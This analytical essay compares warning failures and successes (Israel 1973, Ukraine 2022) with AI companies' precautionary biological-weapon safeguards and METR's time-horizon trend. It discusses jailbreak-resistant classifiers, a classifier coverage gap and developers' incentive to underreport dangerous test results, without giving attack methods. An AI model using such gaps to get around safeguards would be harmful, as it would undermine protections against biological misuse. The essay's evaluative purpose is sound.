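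Confidence in the Concept also led Israeli intelligence to do less to test it. The commission criticised Zeira for not using other means of gathering information that were available to him. American analysts also judged that Sadat would not start a war he expected to lose, despite good evidence that he might. A US review that December called their conclusions "starkly" wrong, according to Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. Israeli arrogance alone therefore cannot fully explain the failure.

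### Signals, noise and lists of indicators

The standard terms for this problem, signals and noise, come from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Signals are evidence of the coming danger, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had plenty of signals in 1941 but could not tell them from the noise until the attack showed which information mattered. About an hour before the attack, for example, radar operators on Oahu saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer on duty was expecting American bombers and told them to disregard it.

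In 1973 Egypt deliberately created much of the noise. Copple describes how, from the late 1960s, it simulated an invasion in a yearly exercise near the canal, so Israeli analysts grew used to seeing troops mass there. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising reservists for that year's exercise. It then announced that it was releasing 20,000 of them, which made an exercise look more likely. The yearly exercises lowered the likelihood ratio of troop movements near the canal, making them weaker evidence of war.

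Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst who wrote a handbook on warning in the 1970s, set out a more systematic method. Analysts list in advance the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as moving ammunition forward, cancelling leave or setting up field hospitals. They then watch for all of these steps and assess the pattern as a whole. Grabo did not think counting the items was enough, because people still have to judge what the enemy intends. The Concept resembled a very bad indicator list, because Israeli analysts treated one item, long-range air power, as a condition for war, so no amount of evidence on the other items could change their conclusion.

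A list should also distinguish strategic warning, which is notice that a serious threat is developing and needs preparation, from tactical warning, which concerns the time, place and method of a particular attack. Israel had fairly good strategic warning in 1973. In May, Roger Merrick, a junior analyst at the US State Department, estimated a better than even chance of an Egyptian-Israeli war within six months if there was no credible American peace initiative, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*. War began in the fifth month. But the army could not tell from strategic warning when to call up its reserves, and Israel could hardly keep them under arms for six months.

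### False alarms and the alert of spring 1973

By October 1973, Israeli leaders had heard several warnings of war. In November 1972 the Mossad reported that Sadat had ordered his army to be ready to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records Zeira telling Meir that the chance of an attempt to cross the canal was "close to zero". Meir was less sure, and told her cabinet that a war would be illogical but might happen anyway. Sadat then postponed the plan. The warning may therefore have been correct about Sadat's intentions at the time, even though it looked like a false alarm to Israel.

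More warnings arrived in the spring, this time of an attack in May. On 24 April, Zeira told ministers that the information came from authorised sources but that Egypt was unlikely to open fire, according to minutes in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the army's chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, prepared the army for war anyway, under the code name Blue-White. No attack came. In the usual account, Israel had paid for an unnecessary alert and Zeira had been proved right, so his reassurances carried more weight in October.

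Many Israelis have argued the opposite, that Egypt and Syria were about to attack that spring and held back because they saw Israel preparing. If so, the alert worked, though it looked like a false alarm. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because either would account for why no attack came.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes the deterrence story. It uses minutes of government and general staff meetings to argue that Israeli leaders did not consider war imminent in spring 1973. They were preparing for the medium and long term, and had called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. They became alarmed when Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt in April, which met the Concept's condition for war. The government then told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer.

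The minutes are strong evidence of what Israeli leaders believed at the time. The evidence that Egypt was not about to attack is weaker, because it draws on memoirs Egyptians wrote later. If the article is right, the spring alert was neither a deterrent success nor much of a false alarm. The article also makes the surprise in October harder to explain, because the government had prepared for war at almost exactly the right time and then disregarded its own instruction.

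Egypt's repeated exercises may have done as much to produce the "cry wolf" effect as Israel's own alerts, including the one in the spring. In testimony quoted in The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, Zeira explained that an officer who sees troops massing along the canal for the fourth time takes it for a drill. According to The Jerusalem Post, Dayan was not convinced even after Marwan's warning on 6 October, partly because similar warnings had proved false.

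### Waiting for better indications

Military intelligence began to lose confidence in its assessment on the morning of Friday 5 October, but it continued to describe war as having a "low probability". The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'* reports from the minutes that Elazar had no proof either way and that Israel's leaders expected "better indications" before an attack. That day Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert and reinforced the front lines, but did not call up the reserves.

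Copple calls this expectation the fallacy of unambiguous warning, meaning the belief that clear evidence will always arrive in time for the final preparations. Copple watched American officers argue for more than 90 minutes about what would count as unambiguous warning and disagree more at the end than at the start. Copple argues that armies should plan to act on ambiguous evidence of how an enemy's forces are positioned and how ready they are.

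Ambiguous evidence is common. If Israel had mobilised every time Egypt massed troops, it would have done so almost every year. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable for reasons like this, and that reforms which prevent one error tend to encourage another. He thought the worst mistakes usually came from leaders rather than from the people collecting the information. He later found that victims of surprise attacks had generally received some warning, but their leaders put off responding because it was costly and they still hoped to avoid war.

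Both motives were present in 1973. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* recounts a conversation before the war in which someone argued for calling up the reserves by comparing the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary call-up would waste money and spoil people's holidays, while failing to call them up before a real attack would be a disaster. This argument follows the cost-loss rule, but it assumes that mobilising would not affect the chance of war. Israeli leaders feared that it might, because Egypt and Syria could take a large call-up as preparation for an Israeli attack and prepare for war themselves. Mobilising might equally have deterred them.

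On the morning of 6 October, Elazar asked for an extensive mobilisation. Dayan was willing to accept two divisions, one for each front. Meir supported Elazar, reasoning that Israel should be in the best possible position if war came. Elazar also proposed striking first from the air, which he said would save many lives, according to minutes that Ynetnews published. Unlike mobilisation, an air strike could take effect within hours. Meir decided against it because she expected to need American weapons and did not want anyone to accuse Israel of starting the war. The Jerusalem Post adds that cloud over the Golan would have prevented the strike there.

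### The Agranat Commission's findings and their critics

The commission, under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, heard 58 witnesses and published a partial report in April 1974. It recommended removing Zeira, his head of research and Elazar. It blamed "obdurate adherence" to the Concept for much of the intelligence failure, but it faulted Elazar for failing to recommend mobilisation as well as for accepting a bad assessment. It said he should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the beginning of that week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to those facing them. At the latest, he should have recommended an extensive one on Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

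That standard bases the response on the enemy's capability, which Israel could observe, instead of its intent, which Israel had to guess. It fits Copple's advice, though the commission was judging with hindsight. The commission blamed Elazar for not recommending mobilisation but decided that Dayan had no duty to go beyond the army's advice. The Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* records Elazar's complaint that the commission had not judged the two men by the same criteria. The commission's report led to Meir's resignation, even though it had praised her decision to mobilise.

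The commission also criticised the system, in which only military intelligence assessed the evidence for the government, while the Mossad collected reports and passed them on. Dissent had little chance of getting through. One intelligence officer, Ya'ari, was reprimanded for sending a warning outside the regular chain of command. The Jerusalem Post's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes how he left his concerns out of his 3 October report, three days before the war.

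Israel adopted reforms to encourage dissenting views, but they did not prevent another surprise attack. Its intelligence services obtained Hamas's plan for a large attack from Gaza more than a year before October 2023. Copple recounts that officials dismissed the plan as "totally imaginative" because they thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities and assumed that the likely Israeli response would deter Hamas. This supports Betts's pessimism, because removing one mistaken theory did not stop analysts from forming another about a different enemy.

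Better warning might also have achieved less in 1973 than the commission supposed. Doran argues in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War* that Israeli leaders would have underestimated the force of the attack even if they had known it was coming. The events of 5 October fit this argument. According to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, Elazar managed the risk sensibly by alerting the regular army, but he and Dayan underestimated how hard it would be for those troops to hold out until the reserves arrived.

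### Ukraine: a warning that several allies did not believe

American and British intelligence services warned their governments about three months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Russian forces moved towards the border from military districts deeper inside Russia, and satellite photographs later showed field hospitals nearby. Russia disguised the build-up as training exercises, much as Egypt had done in 1973. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) gives this as an example of the deception that often precedes a surprise attack.

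Governments mostly agreed that Russia was able to invade, since anyone could buy satellite pictures of the troops. They disagreed about whether President Vladimir Putin intended to use them. American officials thought he did, but warned that he would make the final decision at the last minute, so an order to invade may not have existed in November for anyone to find. Similarly, in 1973 Marwan put the chance of war at 99%, leaving 1% for Sadat changing his mind.

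French and German leaders remained unconvinced. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected an invasion to bring Russia losses that were too heavy when it had other options. As with the Concept, analysts made a reasonable estimate of the losses from war and assumed that the enemy would weigh them in the same way. Past errors also damaged trust in the Americans. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) points to the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier and the surprise at Kabul's fall in 2021. The cry-wolf effect can therefore carry over from one subject to another, even when the new evidence is much better.

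Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was causing panic and harming the economy. He had to consider harms that Washington did not, since a country that openly prepares for invasion can lose investment and frighten its citizens even if none comes.

The Americans and British used the time to share intelligence with allies and publish some of it, which made it harder for Russia to invent a pretext for the war. They also sent anti-tank weapons to Ukraine, agreed on sanctions with other countries and reinforced NATO's eastern members. The idea of publishing intelligence to prevent an attack had also come up in 1973 in connection with Marwan's warning, according to Ynetnews' *How Israel's generals were taken by 'complete surprise' in 1973*.

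None of this deterred Putin, but the sanctions and weapons were still useful, and neither required certainty that the invasion would happen. Although the invasion was correctly predicted, most outside observers misjudged how the war would go. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that Ukraine's resilience surprised these observers because they had overlooked its preparations since Russia's 2014 invasion.

### Degrees of success

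Ikani grades warnings separately on how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well the warning reached decision-makers, and how they received it. Each part is graded as a full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, or complete failure. A warning can score well on one part and badly on another, so calling 1973 a warning failure and 2022 a success leaves out much of the detail.

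Ikani counts the American warning about Ukraine as a success. Applying the same definitions to the other governments gives roughly the following picture.

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Reception by leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | Significant failure: expected no war until the last morning, then gave the wrong hour | Significant failure: earlier doubts did not get through, and the final warning came too late for most options | Moderate: Meir ordered a large call-up but rejected an air strike |
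| United States, 2021–22 | Full success | Full success | Full success: leaders accepted the warning and acted on it |
| France and Germany, 2021–22 | Significant failure: judged an invasion unlikely | Near success: allied warnings arrived in time | Significant failure: leaders did not believe the warnings |

The grades for Israel, France and Germany are debatable. Someone who gives more weight to the reports that reached Israeli leaders before 6 October could grade Israel lower on reception and higher on communication. But the distinction matters for deciding what to fix. Israel needed better analysis, while France and Germany had an accurate warning from an ally and needed a reason to trust it. Faster communication would not have helped any of them much.

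Ikani also quotes the observation that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because leaders who act in time may prevent the event. This is a reason to be careful with Copple's claim that there have been dozens of failures for every success like Ukraine. Attacks that a timely warning prevented are harder for historians to find than attacks that surprised someone, because they leave much less evidence and governments often keep the details secret.

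A high grade from Ikani requires that leaders receive the warning early enough and consider what to do. Ikani does not grade how long their measures take to work, so a high grade does not mean that protection was in place in time.

### How lag affected each outcome

If mobilisation took 48 hours, Israel had to start by two in the afternoon on Thursday 4 October. Egypt announced that day that it was releasing reservists, and Israeli military intelligence did not begin to doubt its assessment until the following morning. Waiting until the analysts became worried would therefore have been too late, even if everyone had acted on their doubts immediately. The commission's final date for a large call-up, Friday morning, would have given the army only about 30 hours. The partial mobilisation it suggested for the beginning of the week would have left enough time, but the army would have had to act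 while its intelligence service still considered war unlikely.

The decision on 6 October took about six hours, from the call that woke Meir to the start of mobilisation. On the planned timetable, the reserves would have been fully in place about 44 hours after the attack began. An instant decision would have reduced that to about 38. These figures are rough, because reservists did not all arrive at once and the army mobilised them faster than ever before. Even so, a quicker decision that morning could have achieved little. To gain much more, Israel would have had to mobilise earlier, shorten the process or build defences that the regular army could hold alone.

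Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments had three months of warning. That was enough time for many measures, such as shipping weapons and negotiating sanctions, provided they did not spend most of it deciding whether to believe the warning. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was still in Kyiv when the invasion began and had a difficult journey home overland.

Ukraine announced a call-up of reservists only two days before the invasion and ordered general mobilisation on the day itself. Despite three months of foreign warning, it had no more time to call up reservists than Israel had wanted in 1973. Shortly before the first strikes, it did move aircraft and air-defence units away from their usual bases, which saved many of them from destruction and took far less time than mobilising an army.

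## Anthropic's decision to activate stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. Like Israel's leaders in 1973, the company had worrying signs but no proof. However, it had already prepared most of its response, and activating it cost far less than mobilizing an army.

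### The biological-weapons threshold

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier Claude models all ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 aimed to stop persistent attempts to misuse a model and to keep criminal or terrorist groups from stealing it.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold when it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company focused on biological weapons because a pandemic could do the most harm.

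The policy also required ASL-3 if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, so the company did not have to find a model dangerous before acting. Anthropic announced the activation as a precaution that the policy allowed, but on a strict reading the policy may have required it, since Anthropic could not place Opus 4 clearly below the threshold.

### What the tests found

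In its system card for Opus 4, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score proves little. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has the ability, which is much harder and usually requires a trial with people. Most of the tests were rule-out tests.

| Test | Result for Opus 4 | Anthropic's bar |
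|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with novices | Plans scored 2.53 times as high as without the model | Up to 2.8 is acceptable, 5 or more adds significant risk |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.83 (best of five attempts) | Below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 (within five attempts) | Same |
| Virology questions with images | Above the experts' average | Experts' average of 22.1% |
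| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | Parts of the task, never all of it | The whole task for at least one pathogen |
| Four sets of laboratory research questions | Human level or better on three | All four |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

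The result of 2.53 was below 2.8, so taken literally, it met the bar for acceptable risk. Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rely on, which is reasonable for such small groups. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the bar. The trial was also badly suited to showing that the model was dangerous. The upper bar was five times the internet group's score, which Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* would be 125%. No model could have reached that if scores stop at 100%.

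The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but many attackers would still have failed because of its mistakes. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the knowledge questions. The virology questions with images no longer helped assess the risk, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on them.

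Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It ruled this out for Sonnet 4, which stayed under ASL-2, and ruled out that either model had crossed the next threshold. So the tests could still distinguish some models from others, and some results could lead the company to rule out the danger.

### Filters and protection of the weights

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check both what users send and what Claude writes. At first they covered only biological weapons. Because an attacker would need help repeatedly over a long period, Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. Anthropic also searched past conversations for misuse, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and exempted vetted researchers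 from some of the filters.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights. For example, an employee who wants access must get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a limited time. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would make them slow to copy and give the company a better chance of noticing a theft. About 5% of employees worked on security or closely related tasks. ASL-3 did not cover state hackers who specifically target Anthropic, or sophisticated insiders.

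The classifiers needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. They also did not always work as planned. One classifier had an eleven-month gap, which became known in 2026.

### Preparing before the evidence arrived

The first usable signal came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic judged the model far enough below the threshold, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected future models to approach or cross the threshold. After that release, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start finding their faults.

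That left about three months, but much of the work had begun earlier. Anthropic had described the two-person rule for access to weights in July 2023 and published its research on the classifiers in January 2025. Before releasing Opus 4, it ran the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paid outsiders to attack them.

Anthropic had already built the safeguards by May, so it had little left to decide. It noted that evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold, so detection slows when speed matters more. If it had waited for the tests before building the safeguards, it would have had to delay the model or release it with weaker protection.

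The safeguards' low cost also made the decision easier. Suppose they cost 1 and would avert half of a harm of 100. Under the cost-loss rule, they are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2%. Leaving them off would then require being at least 98% sure that the model is safe, which is close to what "ruling out" danger means in ordinary speech. Anthropic did not publish such a calculation, but its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a similar reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

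### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and called the rating precautionary.

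OpenAI's reasoning differed somewhat from Anthropic's. OpenAI considered its earlier models already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and ChatGPT agent was only slightly better. It argued that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor can miss this, much as analysts can miss a steady acceleration if they keep redrawing the trend line.

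OpenAI's test results were also mixed. The nonprofit SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. Seven outside experts thought it could cut days of research to minutes, but its errors could set back a fairly experienced user by months. They expected graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience to benefit most.

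OpenAI also gave novices two quizzes, one about the toxin abrin and one about anthrax. The agent had no large effect on their scores. They averaged 50.5% on the abrin quiz with the agent and 44.7% without it, and 36.9% on the anthrax quiz with the agent and 37.8% without it. These results look very different from those of Anthropic's planning trial, but the two are hard to compare because OpenAI tested the product as users would see it, partly to check its safeguards, while Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards.

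OpenAI also prepared well before its decision. It had worked on its biological safeguards for more than a year, and Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that in June the company warned it expected forthcoming models to reach the High level. The safeguards included a quick filter that picked out conversations about biology and a slower one that judged whether they were dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second filter caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer real dangers.

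The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the rating in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. OpenAI gave the same precautionary rating to GPT-5's reasoning model in 2025. It was still treating its new models as High in biology in August 2026, and precautionary activation had become its normal practice by then.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Most of the evidence in 2025 came from written answers and plans. People can write a good plan and still fail in the laboratory, where they need manual skills and have to notice when an experiment is going wrong. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that a 2024 laboratory pilot found no benefit from Claude. But the pilot had only eight participants, and even those without Claude did surprisingly well, so Anthropic helped pay for a much larger trial.

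Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, including Opus 4, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025, and nobody taught them the techniques. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy.

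| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Core tasks, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The groups with and without AI did not differ significantly in how many people completed the core tasks, or any single task. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Because so few people had finished, the researchers added pooled estimates afterwards, and from these they estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps with a typical task. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. But the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than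 any single model.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers planned it on the assumption that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the completion rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The observed split of four to five completions is only about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds. Someone who had thought a doubling 30% likely and no effect 70% likely should still think a doubling about 15% likely.

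The trial may also have been easier or harder than a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker might struggle to obtain, and the organisers had simplified some of the tasks. But an attacker might be more determined, have longer than eight weeks and be better at using AI than people with four hours of training. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on biology tasks done entirely on computers, novices with AI did better than those with only the internet, and in some cases better than experts. So the models seem to have helped much more with planning and analysis than with laboratory work.

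### Was the activation a false alarm?

Nobody has established whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The trial makes a very large effect on laboratory work unlikely, but Anthropic never defined "significantly help" as a particular increase in laboratory success. Its bars of 2.8 and 5 applied to written plans. The danger added by any given increase is also uncertain. Forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The absence of an attack would not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold, because the filters might have prevented one or nobody might have tried.

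Anthropic's decision was sound given the evidence at the time. In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined eight AI companies' tests for biological risk and concluded that they were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests suggested the danger was plausible and could not rule it out. The safeguards imposed little burden, and Anthropic could remove them if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

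Waiting for better evidence would have achieved little. The trial's results came out nearly nine months after the release of Opus 4 and were still inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) noted that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. By July 2026, Anthropic was treating a later model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. If that assessment is right, Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards at most about fourteen months before it needed them, and it used that time to improve them.

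### The case against "cannot rule out"

Critics can object that nobody can prove a model harmless, so a "cannot rule out" standard will eventually apply to every capable model. Anthropic's later experience partly supports this objection. By February 2026, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". Once every leading model is in that zone, a precautionary rating does little to distinguish them.

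The reply is that the rating still requires the company to put safeguards in place, and that the company is best able to reduce the uncertainty. If safeguards were required only after proof of danger, the company would benefit from testing less. Ho and Berg point out that AI companies already have an incentive to test too little or underreport dangerous results. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company that wants to avoid the safeguards has to produce good evidence that they are unnecessary.

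Sceptics of the biological risk also argue that the tests leave out the hardest parts of making a weapon, such as manual skill and access to a laboratory. On this view, companies fail to rule out the danger mainly because they test the wrong things. Hong and colleagues' results make this objection stronger than it was in 2025. Ho and Berg answered that many people already have access to laboratories, and that some of the practical knowledge beginners lack can be put into words, so a model could supply it. They agreed that only physical trials could fully answer the sceptics, but doubted that companies could run them for every model.

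Another weakness is that one company's precautions apply only to its own models. In May 2025 OpenAI already offered models of broadly similar ability and had not yet given them its High rating, and Ho and Berg found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. An attacker blocked by Claude could try another model, so Claude's filters prevent a smaller share of the harm. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made its argument weak. Some companies introduced similar biological filters, but a finding that a model was dangerous would probably have persuaded more companies to do so.

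The standard is also much easier to follow when safeguards cost little. In 2026 Anthropic judged that it had introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but that the protections it had planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited RAND's view that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state attackers. If a measure costs 30 units and would avert half of a 100-unit harm, it is justified only when the chance of danger is above 60%, so being unable to rule out the danger would not be enough. Anthropic would face a harder decision of this kind over its later threshold for faster AI research.

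## The faster trend in AI time horizons, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's biological tests each assessed one model. A change in the pace of progress can only be seen by comparing several models, so it takes longer to confirm. The best-known public measure of that pace is METR's time horizon. In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and by November 2026 it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons grow roughly threefold in a year at the older pace and tenfold at the newer one.

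### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's method, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), starts by timing people. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take about 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.

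An AI model then attempts each task about eight times. Its success rate tends to fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β determines how steeply p falls as t increases. The time horizon h is the task length at which p = 0.5.

Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The curve that fits both has β = 1 and h = 60 minutes, since 1/(1 + 15/60) is 0.8 and 1/(1 + 240/60) is 0.2. The model's time horizon is therefore one hour, even if nobody tested it on a one-hour task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to this example, with a horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes.

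To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises from one hour to four in 14 months, the horizon has doubled twice, or once every seven months.

A one-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for an hour or that it has an even chance on every one-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

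### The hint of early 2025

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 212 days for models from 2019 to early 2025. For the 2024 models alone, the doubling time was about half that, but the researchers thought the difference was hard to distinguish from noise, which was reasonable with so few models. They had the same problem in earlier exploratory work, and dealt with it by writing very short tasks so they could test models as old as GPT-2. The longer history made the estimated trend steadier but less sensitive to a recent change, because most of that history came from before 2024.

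Kwa and colleagues also described the two explanations that people were still debating a year later. Developers had begun to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to train models to carry out long series of steps. This might speed up progress for years, or it might give a one-time boost that ends once developers have made the easy gains. Kwa and colleagues leaned towards a lasting increase.

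The next evidence came within a month, when METR added OpenAI's o3 to its chart on 16 April 2025. A revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that o3 was above the long-run trend by a margin that would be very unusual if that trend still held (p = 0.006). This strengthened the evidence of a change, although one model could not rule out a one-off jump. The revision also raised the estimated doubling time for 2024 models from 104 days to 143, which made the apparent change smaller.

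### New tasks change the trend

METR (2026) revised its task suite in January 2026, increasing it from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 (171–249) |
| March 2025 | 2024 only | 104 |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) |
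| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2023 | 131 (107–161) |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 |
| November 2026 | Public models, on a further set of tasks | About 110 |

The new tasks made progress look faster mainly by changing the time horizon estimates for existing models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

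Another weakness of the long tasks was that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates were too high, they would inflate the horizons of recent models much more than those of older ones, which would look like acceleration. Even so, the old pace of about 200 days, which was within the interval for models since 2023 on the old tasks, fell outside it on the new ones.

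### Running out of tasks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in February, first reporting about 14.5 hours and then correcting this to about 12 in March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too low.

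However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end was about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier, so the interval by itself was compatible with anything from no progress to a twelvefold increase. The uncertainty about progress was somewhat smaller than the interval suggests. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so METR can compare two models more reliably than it can measure either one.

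The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could solve most of the suite, leaving few tasks hard enough to show where its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of about 16 hours and a model completes five. With so few tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, which corresponds to horizons of 4 to 64 hours on the curve in the earlier example. Forty such tasks would narrow the range to about 8 to 30 hours. But timing people on even one of these tasks takes days of professional work, and realistic long tasks are often too complex to grade automatically.

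In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added no more models to the chart until November. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would have more than tripled between the two updates.

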